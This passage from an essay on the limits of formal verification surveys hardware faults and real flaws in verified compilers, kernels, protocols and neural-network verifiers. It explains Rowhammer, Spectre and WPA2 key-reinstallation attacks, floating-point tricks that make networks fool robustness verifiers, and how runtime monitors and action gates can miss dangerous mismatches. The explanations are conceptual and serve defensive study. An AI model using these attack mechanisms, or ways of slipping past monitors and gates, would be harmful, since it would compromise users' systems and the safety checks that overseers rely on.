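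Charter went into liquidation before the case could come to trial, so no court ever decided what "proof" meant. By late June, questions about the company's liquidators were appearing in Hansard.

### Rowhammer: reading one row changes another

Cohn had said that VIPER's block model omitted electrical effects and timing, and that unsuspected errors seemed particularly likely in those areas. Later discoveries have confirmed her concern about both.

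A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip rewrites every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the chip switches on a wire that runs along it, and each switch makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program reads one row often enough before the next rewrite, a bit in another row can flip, which is called the Rowhammer effect.

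Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, from three major manufacturers. As few as 139,000 accesses could cause an error, and up to one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. A year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used the effect to give an ordinary program full control of a computer. Newer memory has built-in defences, but in 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the recent DDR5 modules they tried.

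Rowhammer falsifies the machine model, because repeatedly reading memory can change variables stored nearby. Hoare's rule for assignment assumes that assigning to one variable leaves the others unchanged, and few people would think to add a rule for changes caused by reading.

### Spectre: correct results, leaked secrets

A modern processor often has to wait for data from memory. While it waits, it predicts which way the program will go and keeps executing, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Paul Kocher and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) how to extract secrets from this discarded work.

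Suppose a program checks that x is a valid position in a list before it reads item x. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies one that points beyond the list to a secret byte whose value is, say, 83. While the check is still waiting for data, the processor reads the byte and uses it to look up entry 83 in a second table. The check fails and the processor discards the result, but entry 83 is still in the *cache*, a small fast memory for recently used data. The attacker times how long each of the table's 256 entries takes to read and finds that entry 83 is the fastest. Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second this way with unoptimized code.

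Spectre does not refute a proof that a program gives the right outputs, because it leaves no register with a wrong value. It exploits the cache and timing, which the usual machine model omits, so a theorem about outputs in that model does not guarantee secrecy. Researchers have since built models that include the processor's guesses and the memory addresses an attacker might observe. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues (2020), in *Spectector*, used one to check whether a program leaks more when the processor guesses than when it does not. Their result covers only the observations included in the model.

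### Cores that compute wrong results

Some cores, the individual processors on a chip, compute wrong results. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. One core made an encryption error that it exactly reversed when decrypting. Data encrypted and decrypted there came back intact, but any other core decrypted it to gibberish. A round-trip check on that core, like the zlib theorem's, would have missed the error.

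*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Harish Dixit and colleagues, 2021) describes an investigation at Meta into files that went missing during decompression. The cause was a processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. No error message appeared, and the software treated the files as empty.

These cores do not match the machine model, in which the sum is correct. A proof down to the gates would not have helped, because the design was sound and the fault was in an individual chip. Engineers at Alibaba tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in every 10,000 were faulty. In 2025 Meta reported about one fault per thousand AI accelerator chips. The figures are hard to compare because the companies use different tests, and each test finds only the faults it triggers.

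### Measured rates and richer models

Engineers can reply that a fault with a known rate is something they can design for. Error-correcting memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Rowhammer can flip several bits in the same 64, so Kim and colleagues proposed a different defence. Whenever a program has used a row, the chip rewrites one of the two neighbours with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each neighbour therefore has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a rewrite. If an attack needs 100,000 accesses, the chance that a neighbour misses every rewrite is

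(1 − 1/2,000)^100,000 ≈ 2 × 10^−22

Even an attacker who tries again every 64 milliseconds for a year has only about 1 chance in 10^13 of succeeding. This follows from a richer model, in which reading a row disturbs its neighbours. Its weak premise is that an attack needs 100,000 accesses. By 2020 some of the same researchers had found chips that needed fewer than 10,000, and with 10,000 the formula gives about 1 chance in 150 per attempt. The formula was still correct, but somebody had to measure the new chips and raise the rewriting rate.

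Richer models can also cover events that VIPER's specification left out. The FM8502's model includes an "oracle", a parameter that stands for unpredictable resets and memory delays. This let its developers prove that the processor works however long the memory takes to respond.

### Three processors for the water heater

The water heater's program compares each reading with a stored threshold of 80, which is 01010000 in binary. If the first bit flips, the threshold becomes 208. The water never gets that hot, so the heater stays on and the water boils. The proof that the program meets its specification is still valid, but the machine model M included the premise that a stored number stays the same, and the flip made that premise false.

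Four of the eight possible flips are safe. The worst-case temperature was 8 degrees above the threshold, so thresholds of 81 and 82 still keep the water within 90 °C, and thresholds of 16 and 64 make it cooler. The other four flips give thresholds of 84, 88, 112 and 208, and each can break the requirement.

The owner could install three processors and let the majority decide. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously in a year, and the failures are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two fail:

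3 × (1/1,000)² × (999/1,000) + (1/1,000)³ ≈ 3 in a million

This makes the heater more than 300 times safer, as long as the part that counts the votes works. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that makes all three processors fail at once, such as a surge in a shared power supply. The total chance of failure rises to about 103 in a million, and the heater is only about 10 times safer than with one processor. Adding more processors would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

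VIPER's developers designed its successor, the VIPER 1A, to run in pairs that stop if their results differ. A pair would be enough for the water heater if stopping also cuts the power, but an aircraft in flight usually needs its computers to keep running. Kershaw (1990), in *VIPER project*, called redundancy and formal design complementary, since redundancy guards against ordinary component failures and formal design against faults that every copy shares. If a programmer typed 180 instead of 80, three healthy processors would all boil the water, and a proof against the specification would have caught the mistake before installation.

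## Verified compilers and operating systems put to the test

Nobody finished the proof of VIPER, so testing VIPER could not show how well a fully verified system holds up. By 2009 two larger projects, CompCert and seL4, had proofs that were complete within stated limits. CompCert is a C compiler whose development Xavier Leroy led at INRIA, a French research institute. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Researchers have since tried hard to find faults in both, and in other verified software.

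### CompCert's theorem

A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler mistranslates the code. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* gives a theorem that rules this out: if CompCert translates a source program without reporting an error, and the source program has behaviour B, the translated program also has behaviour B. A behaviour includes whether the program stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong", and all its inputs and outputs.

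CompCert's correctness theorem does not apply to source programs that go wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. As Leroy notes, a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need.

Leroy could leave parts of the compiler unproved. A program may use hundreds of variables, but a processor has only a few registers to hold them, so the compiler has to decide which variables can share a register. Two variables conflict if the program needs them at the same time. The heuristic that finds a good assignment is hard to verify, but checking an assignment only requires looking at each conflicting pair, so Leroy left the heuristic unproved and proved the checker. If the heuristic makes a mistake, the user gets an error message instead of a faulty program. Proof assistants divide the work in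 the same way, with a kernel that checks proofs found by other code.

### seL4's theorem

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, an executable specification adds the data structures, and the C code is what runs. They proved that each level *refines* the one above, meaning it does only what the upper level allows. Any Hoare triple that holds for the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code. If the proof's assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs too.

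The table gives the developers' figures from around 2009. The number of verified lines in seL4 comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it.

| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 5,900 lines, written in Coq | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 are verified, and 600 of assembly code |
| Proof | About 32,000 lines of Coq | 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries |
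| Effort | About 3 person-years for compiler and proof | About 20 person-years for the proof and 2 for the kernel |
| Assumed to be correct | The formal definitions of C and of PowerPC assembly code; the parser, assembler and linker; the tools that make the Coq text executable; Coq | The C compiler; the assembly code; the start-up code; the management of caches; the hardware |

Leroy worried least about Coq and most about the formal definitions, because a proof cannot show that those definitions agree with the C standard and with how programmers use the language. CompCert grew from 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years of work, reported in Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years by 2018, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

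The proof of seL4 revealed 144 defects in its C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and a port to another processor. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update. In one, the code checked for 0, but the hardware used 255 to signal "no interrupt". Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to fix errors in the algorithms or the design.

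Klein and colleagues accept a hypothetical cynic's point that proving code matches its specification shows only that the two have exactly the same bugs. But they answer that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily.

Maurer claimed in 1979 that changing one subroutine leaves the proofs of the others valid. This held up well for a new system call that combined existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another new feature changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a year to verify, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. A kernel has many such invariants, so Maurer's rule is less useful for a kernel than for a program with well-separated parts.

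### What the seL4 team still tests

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later extended the proof down to the binary code, so that it no longer assumes the C compiler is correct, and up to the control of access rights. These proofs do not cover every version of the kernel. The table lists what Klein told Paulson his team still tests, and the right-hand column adds why each test is still useful despite the proof.

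| What the team tests | Why the proof is not enough |
|---|---|
| Code that the proof assumes to be correct | A false assumption undermines the theorem. |
| Versions of the kernel without a proof | The theorem is about other versions. |
| Whether verified code does what the developers intended | The specification may not express their intention. |
| Speed and other properties involving time | The functional specification does not cover them. |
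| The kernel together with libraries and frameworks | These are separate programs. |

The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. They also report that, over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. A "functional error" here means a departure from the specification, so the claim does not cover mistakes in the specification itself or attacks such as Spectre and Rowhammer.

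### Random programs against eleven compilers

The best evidence of CompCert's reliability comes from researchers outside the project. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. If one version's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined and allows several effects for others, so Csmith had to avoid generating programs whose output depended on either kind of operation.

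In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert was no exception at first. One of the functions it got wrong was

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, and −1 is smaller than either, so the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0, as it would if it had treated −1 as a huge positive number. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source text for the verified passes. Leroy's team responded partly by extending the proof to some of that code.

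Two more bugs involved the formal definition of PowerPC assembly code. CompCert produced an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. The definition omitted this limit because the developers expected the assembler to reject out-of-range numbers. It did, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

After these repairs, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert without finding another case of wrong code. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no such errors. They never found an error in its "middle end", the part that optimizes the program, whereas 49 of the 79 GCC bugs were in GCC's middle end.

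CompCert had fewer chances to go wrong, since it performed only basic optimizations that Leroy describes as textbook technology of the early 1990s. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Csmith also found 2 bugs in GCC and 9 in LLVM that produced wrong code even with optimization switched off. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so we cannot judge from the six years of testing how CompCert handles those.

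### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers and follows a protocol for handling crashes and delays. The researchers spent eight months reading and testing the code, partly by feeding it faulty network traffic and files, and found 16 bugs.

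| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the operating system sent a signal at the wrong moment, IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program. |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | Verdi expected a whole request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when only part of it had arrived. |
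| Protocols | 0 | |

The interface code passes data between the proved program and the network or disk. It is only a few hundred lines in each system, but the proofs assume it works correctly. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a data item. The server misparsed the name and ran both commands, then answered later requests with the wrong values. Chapar used a protocol designed for a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one.

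Fonseca and colleagues searched for errors in the protocols and found none, which is impressive because the mature unverified systems they examined for comparison had many. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, which sells testing tools, also reports bugs in several programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft had a formal specification, but nobody had proved that these programs obeyed it.

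Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the comparison was unfair and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues could not answer that, nor could Yang and colleagues. The seL4 team estimated that a second verified kernel would take 8 person-years, compared with 4 for an ordinary one. Nobody knows how reliable the ordinary kernel would be if its developers spent another 4 person-years testing it.

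### Hackers on board a helicopter

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, let hackers attack a helicopter that used seL4. The test was part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which lasted from 2012 to 2017. The helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers divided its mission computer into compartments and relied on seL4 to keep them apart. One compartment held an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera.

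The red team of hackers started with control of the camera's Linux system and had six weeks to reach the rest of the helicopter's computer. They could crash the camera's system, but they could not get out of its compartment or interfere with the flight controls. In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

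No proof covered the whole helicopter. The trial mainly tested whether seL4 isolates one program from another, which depends on how engineers set up the access rights. If they had let the camera's system write to the memory of the flight controls, the red team could have succeeded without finding a fault in seL4. For some versions of the kernel, the seL4 project has since verified a program that sets up the access rights from a written description. Isolation also gives limited protection against an attacker who can mislead the flight controls from outside, for instance with a false satellite-navigation signal.

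### The Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, broke a protocol that other researchers had proved secure. In WPA2, which then protected most Wi-Fi networks, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues had proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure who the other is.

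The device installs the key when it receives the third message, then numbers the packets it sends. It combines each packet's number with the key to make a *keystream*, a string of random-looking bits, which it uses to encrypt the packet. The device must never use the same number twice with the same key. But if the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third, and the device reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

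Two packets then have the same keystream. The operation ⊕ compares two strings and gives 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the keystream is 0111 and the two packets are 0110 and 1010:

0110 ⊕ 0111 = 0001

1010 ⊕ 0111 = 1101

The attacker sees only 0001 and 1101. XORing them cancels the keystream and gives 1100. Many packets have predictable contents, so he can often guess the first one, 0110, and compute the second as 1100 ⊕ 0110 = 1010.

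The 2005 theorem is still true, since the attacker never learns the key, but it did not include the property that a device never installs the same key twice. The mistake was in the standard itself, so even a device proven to follow it would have been vulnerable.

### Faults found in 2026

AI agents have made this kind of testing much easier. To test the Lean translation of zlib described earlier, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not know about the proof and give up, and then gave the code to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the Lean code and reported that this was one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed.

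To trigger the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, mentioned earlier, a crafted file of 156 bytes only had to claim that its contents were 2^64 − 1 bytes long. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23

A 64-bit number wraps around to zero at 2^64, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read all of the supposed contents into them. The denial-of-service bug was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

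Encryption software has produced a more heated dispute. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen (which he calls CE Labs). Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake, stopped the messaging service Signal from decrypting some messages. Another let a counter overflow and repeat a number meant to be used only once, the same weakness that Vanhoef and Piessens had exploited.

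Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", but acknowledged that users have to trust the verification tools, the compilers and the hand-written code around the proved parts. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed the claim about verified code. By April, Symbolic Software's count had risen to 16 vulnerabilities in six projects. According to its *The Verification Facade* (2026), these included wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms as well as bugs in unverified code.

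The dispute is partly about what "verified" means, as it was with VIPER. A proof that relies on a false axiom can pass the checker without establishing that the code is correct. Cryspen's customers would probably still have called such code verified. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, also objects to the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of the proofs. He claims that it changes details that matter for security. If so, the theorem is about a slightly different program. Both companies have a stake in the outcome, so it would help if someone independent checked the list.

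### Why the faults lie at the edges

The pattern in these cases follows partly from logic, since a program cannot contain an error that a theorem rules out if the theorem's premises are true and the checker works. The tests are informative because the premises might have been false. If Leroy's definition of C had been badly wrong, Csmith would probably have found wrong code from the verified passes, but it found only the missing limit on 16-bit numbers.

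Compilers are unusually well suited to proof because their users mostly want a faithful translation, and both the source program and its translation have formal definitions. A kernel is less suited because it depends more on its hardware, and a helicopter is less suited still because it depends on almost everything around it.

Where the unproved part is small, engineers can test it thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test the boundary of the proved code rather than the code itself, and these tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs the team found. A missing property is harder to find by testing. The Wi-Fi flaw went unnoticed for twelve years after the proof, and testing whether devices followed the standard would not have exposed it, because the standard called for reinstalling the key.

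## Proofs about machines that move in the physical world

The theorems about CompCert and seL4 describe what software does inside a computer. A robot's buyer wants to know that it will not drive into a wall, which depends on the brakes and the floor as well as the program. A *hybrid system* is a mathematical model of all three. The program changes variables in separate steps, and between steps differential equations describe how quantities such as position and speed change continuously.

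Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out a logic for proving things about hybrid systems. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues built the provers KeYmaera and KeYmaera X on it. A typical formula is

P → [α]Q

which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α. This works like Hoare's triple {P} α {Q}, except that α can contain motion. A run may stop at any moment, so Q has to be true the whole time. Many of the world assumptions W therefore move from the engineers' papers into α, and Q can be the requirement R itself, for example that the robot and the wall never touch. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists early uses of KeYmaera, including lane control for cars, the European Train Control System and surgical robots.

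### A robot that must be able to stop

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot driving along curves never hits a stationary obstacle. The model is simpler for a robot that drives straight at a wall:

```
repeat any number of times:
    choose one:
        brake:       a := −b
        accelerate:  a := A   (only if d > safe distance)
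    then, for at most e seconds:
        d' = −v,  v' = a,  while v ≥ 0
```

Here d is the robot's distance to the wall, v is its speed, a is its acceleration, and a prime marks a rate of change. The brakes slow the robot at rate b, the motor speeds it up at a rate of at most A, and e is the longest time between two decisions.

The safe distance comes from the worst case. A robot that has just decided to accelerate may not get another chance to brake for e seconds. By then it has travelled e·v + A·e²/2 and reached a speed of v + A·e. Braking from that speed takes (v + A·e)/b seconds, at half that speed on average, so the robot needs another (v + A·e)²/(2b) to stop. Multiplying out the square gives

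(v + A·e)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)·(A·e²/2 + e·v)

and adding the distance covered before braking gives the rule that the robot may accelerate only if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·e²/2 + e·v)

At 20 metres a second, with b = 8, A = 2 and e = 0.1, this is 25 + 1.25 × 2.01, or about 27.5 metres.

The proof needs a loop invariant, as Hoare's division program did. Here the invariant is d > v²/(2b), which means that the robot could still stop in time if it braked now. While the robot brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. So does v²/(2b), because its derivative is v·v'/b and v' is −b. The difference between them stays constant, so the invariant holds during braking, and proving this doesn't require solving the differential equations. If the robot accelerates instead, the safe distance guarantees that the invariant still holds at the end of the cycle. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d stays above zero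 and the robot never touches the wall.

The model does not specify how the robot chooses between braking and accelerating, so the theorem covers every controller that obeys the rule, even one that learned to drive by trial and error. KeYmaera X has a trusted core of under 2,000 lines, but it passes questions about real-number arithmetic to Mathematica or Z3. These much larger programs must also be trusted unless their answers are checked.

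### A wet road

Suppose rain halves the braking power, so that b = 4. The rule now requires 50 + 1.5 × 2.01, or about 53 metres. A robot that still assumes b = 8 and brakes at 27.5 metres reaches the wall with

v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 27.5 = 180

which is a speed of about 13 metres a second. If it had used its permission to accelerate for another tenth of a second, it would hit the wall at about 14. The theorem is still valid, but its premise about the brakes is false, much as the premise about the landing gear was false at Warsaw.

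Engineers can choose a weaker premise. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version for slippery ground, in which the brakes may deliver only a known fraction of the power the controller commands. With a fraction of one half, the robot stops in time on the wet road, but it has to keep 53 metres away even when the road is dry. On ice, with b = 1, it would need about 206 metres, so the weaker premise fails there too. The robot could adjust b to the surface, but its safety would then depend on how well it detects ice.

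The model also has to define which collisions are the robot's fault, because no robot can stop a cyclist from riding into it. Mitsch and colleagues proved *passive safety*, meaning that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. The proof assumes an upper limit on how fast obstacles move. The robot in the example takes up to 2.6 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 2 metres a second covers 5.25 metres in that time, so the safe distance grows to almost 33 metres. Passive safety still allows the robot to stop right in front of a cyclist who cannot brake in time. A stronger theorem guarantees that the robot leaves others room to stop, but it requires further assumptions about their brakes and reactions.

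Safety requirements can prevent a robot from moving at all. In one example from Mitsch and colleagues, obstacles can move at 2 metres a second and the robot has 25 centimetres of clearance at a door, so its highest safe speed is zero. Because a robot that never moves is safe, the researchers proved separately that theirs can reach a destination. For a crossing, they had to assume that the other vehicle never stops in the middle and blocks the way.

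### Safe regions for ACAS X

The same method can handle a system whose designers did not have a proof in mind. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, warns pilots of a possible collision and gives them advice, such as to climb or descend, which it chooses from a table. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, so a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases.

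Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues avoided this by ignoring the table at first. They worked out the *safe region* of each piece of advice, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their theorem, here with L for the safe region:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

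The current advice is safe at the start. In each round the system either gives new advice, which must pass the test ?L, or keeps the old advice (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration that the model allows, and the aircraft move. The star means any number of rounds, and "nocol" means no collision.

A collision here means any intrusion into a zone around the aircraft shaped like a hockey puck. The model shows the encounter from the side, with the height of the aircraft and the horizontal distance between them. Suppose two aircraft at the same height approach each other at 200 metres a second, and the puck has a radius of 150 metres and extends 30 metres above and below the aircraft. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb when they are 2,150 metres apart, which is 10 seconds before the other aircraft reaches the edge of the puck.

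The pilot takes 4 seconds to react. He then needs 3 seconds to reach a climb rate of 7.5 metres a second, which gains 11.25 metres, and climbs at that rate for the last 3 seconds:

11.25 + 3 × 7.5 = 33.75

That is enough, but if he takes 5 seconds to react, he gains only 26.25 metres and the other aircraft enters the puck. Whether the advice is safe therefore depends on a one-second difference in the pilot's reaction time, and engineers have to study pilots to learn how quickly they react.

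The proof in KeYmaera X took hundreds of hours of human interaction, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). Jeannin and colleagues then compared their safe regions with a version of the real system and found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem. These counterexamples were useful to the developers, but they did not show that aircraft would collide. The basic model counts advice as safe only if the pilot will never need further advice, whereas the real system can correct itself a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues also studied regions that allow for such corrections.

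Their original model assumed that the other aircraft would hold its course and speed. The 2021 work replaced this with a *hybrid game*, in which the other pilot decides independently and may make matters worse, perhaps through confusion. The theorem then covers many more encounters, but the model must still limit how the other aircraft can move, because no advice could protect a pilot from an aircraft that can climb at any speed.

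### Monitors derived from the model

Platzer points out that renaming the file "bouncing-ball.kyx" to "car.kyx" and proving the theorem in it makes no car safer. The prover cannot check which machine a model describes. His answer is ModelPlex, a method that uses the model from the proof to derive a *runtime monitor*, which checks during operation whether the observed world still fits that model.

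The monitor tests whether any run of the model leads from the measurements at the previous check to the current ones. A robot's computer could not search through all the runs in time, so KeYmaera X reduces the question in advance to arithmetic on the measured values and proves that the reduction is correct. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not reveal everything.

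Part of the monitor checks decisions before the robot carries them out. Suppose the robot is driving at 20 metres a second, 26 metres from the wall, and a learned controller issues a command to accelerate. The rule requires about 27.5 metres for that, so the monitor rejects the command and the robot brakes instead, which takes 25 metres. The guarantee still holds in full because the brakes and the floor fit the model, even though the controller's command broke the rule.

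When the physical world doesn't match the model, detecting the mismatch may not prevent a crash. In the model, a robot that brakes from 20 metres a second for a tenth of a second slows to 19.2. On the wet road it slows only to 19.6, and an accurate speedometer lets the monitor detect the difference at once. But the wall is now 25.5 metres away, and the robot needs 48 metres to stop. ModelPlex responds to a mismatch with a fail-safe action such as stopping, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so it still hits the wall at about 13 metres a second.

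Once the monitor detects such a mismatch, the original theorem guarantees only that the robot was safe at the last check it passed. Any further guarantee needs another proof whose premises are true in the new situation. Mitsch and colleagues write that the fail-safe action ensures that the safety proofs carry over to the real robot, but this is true only if the action works under the conditions that caused the alarm. If the robot had tested its brakes 60 metres from the wall, it would have discovered the problem while it still had ample room to stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping.

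Some mismatches are harmless. Platzer gives the example of a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. Every real ball loses some speed and so fails the check, but it still never rises above its starting height.

A monitor can also miss a dangerous mismatch. When the water heater's sensor sticks at 20, a monitor derived from the original assumptions raises no alarm, because a constant reading is consistent with water that warms by *at most* 1 degree a second. To catch the fault, the engineers would have to add an assumption that the water warms by at least some amount when the heater has been on for a minute. This makes the model easier to contradict, as a monitor requires, but it also causes false alarms whenever somebody runs a bath and cold water flows into the tank. This trade-off is manageable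 for a tank with a handful of variables, but it would be much harder for the world models that some researchers want for general AI.

### Proofs about neural networks and rounding

ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but processors round. Platzer and colleagues dealt with this in VeriPhy, a set of tools that turns a monitor into machine code with a proof for each stage. Many people who verified neural networks were less careful about rounding.

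A network that classifies images is *robust* around a given image if every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel gets the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a verifier designed to prove robustness. They dimmed an image to the point where the verifier still accepted it but would have rejected it if the brightness were reduced by another ten-millionth. Then they took the image within ε of the dimmed one that came closest to getting a different label, and made tiny random changes to its pixels.

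The researchers tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, using five common ways of computing the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image within the permitted distance that got a different label, even though the verifier had ruled out any such image. The method with the largest rounding errors, a fast one for graphics processors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

Images so close to the limit are rare, and Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness to find them. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes similar failures around unaltered test images. Jia and Rinard rejected the remedy of proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody had proved that this margin is large enough, and an attacker who designs the network can make it magnify a rounding error ten million times.

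By 2025 many verifiers accounted for rounding in their own calculations, but rounding on the computer that runs the network was still a problem. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, a computer working from left to right evaluates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 as 0, because the format has no room for the last digit of 2^53 + 1. It evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 as 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

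In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit differences in how computers do arithmetic. Part of the network runs a calculation whose result depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and the network uses that result to switch to different labels in the environment the attacker has chosen. Their attacks misled every verifier they tested. A verifier with perfect precision would not have helped, because its proof would apply to the ideal network, and the network on the customer's machine behaves differently. Hoare had made the same point in 1969 with his three versions of 3 + 1.

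Researchers have since tried to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general tools for checking software can do this, after earlier attempts had mixed results. It also shows that the 32-bit version of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their intermediate results, sometimes decreases as its input grows, although the mathematical function never does. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) continued work on the problem.

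Another option is to change the network's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggested restricting its numbers to multiples of a fixed step large enough that rounding to the nearest multiple removes any error. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit. Either would let a proof cover the network people actually use, provided nobody later moves it to faster hardware that rounds differently.

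## What could be proved about a logic-based agent's decisions

People can read a logic-based agent's assumptions about the world in its knowledge base, whereas nobody can list a neural network's assumptions by reading its numbers. No artificial general intelligence of this kind exists, but a design is easy to sketch. An *inference engine* derives new sentences from those in the knowledge base. A *gate*, a short piece of code between the engine and the motors, lets an action a through only if the engine has derived the sentence Safe(a).

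McCarthy's founding idea was that a program should act once it has deduced that it should. The gate also requires the agent to have deduced that the act is safe.

### Three theorems

Somebody who calls such an agent "provably safe" might have any of these three theorems in mind:

| Theorem | What it states | What its proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The engine derives only sentences that follow from the knowledge base. | The engine's code and a machine model |
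| Gate | The agent never performs an action unless the engine has derived that it is safe. | The gate's code, a machine model, and a proof that no other code can reach the motors |
| No harm | No action of the agent causes harm. | The soundness and gate theorems, true axioms, and a definition of "safe" that rules out every harm |

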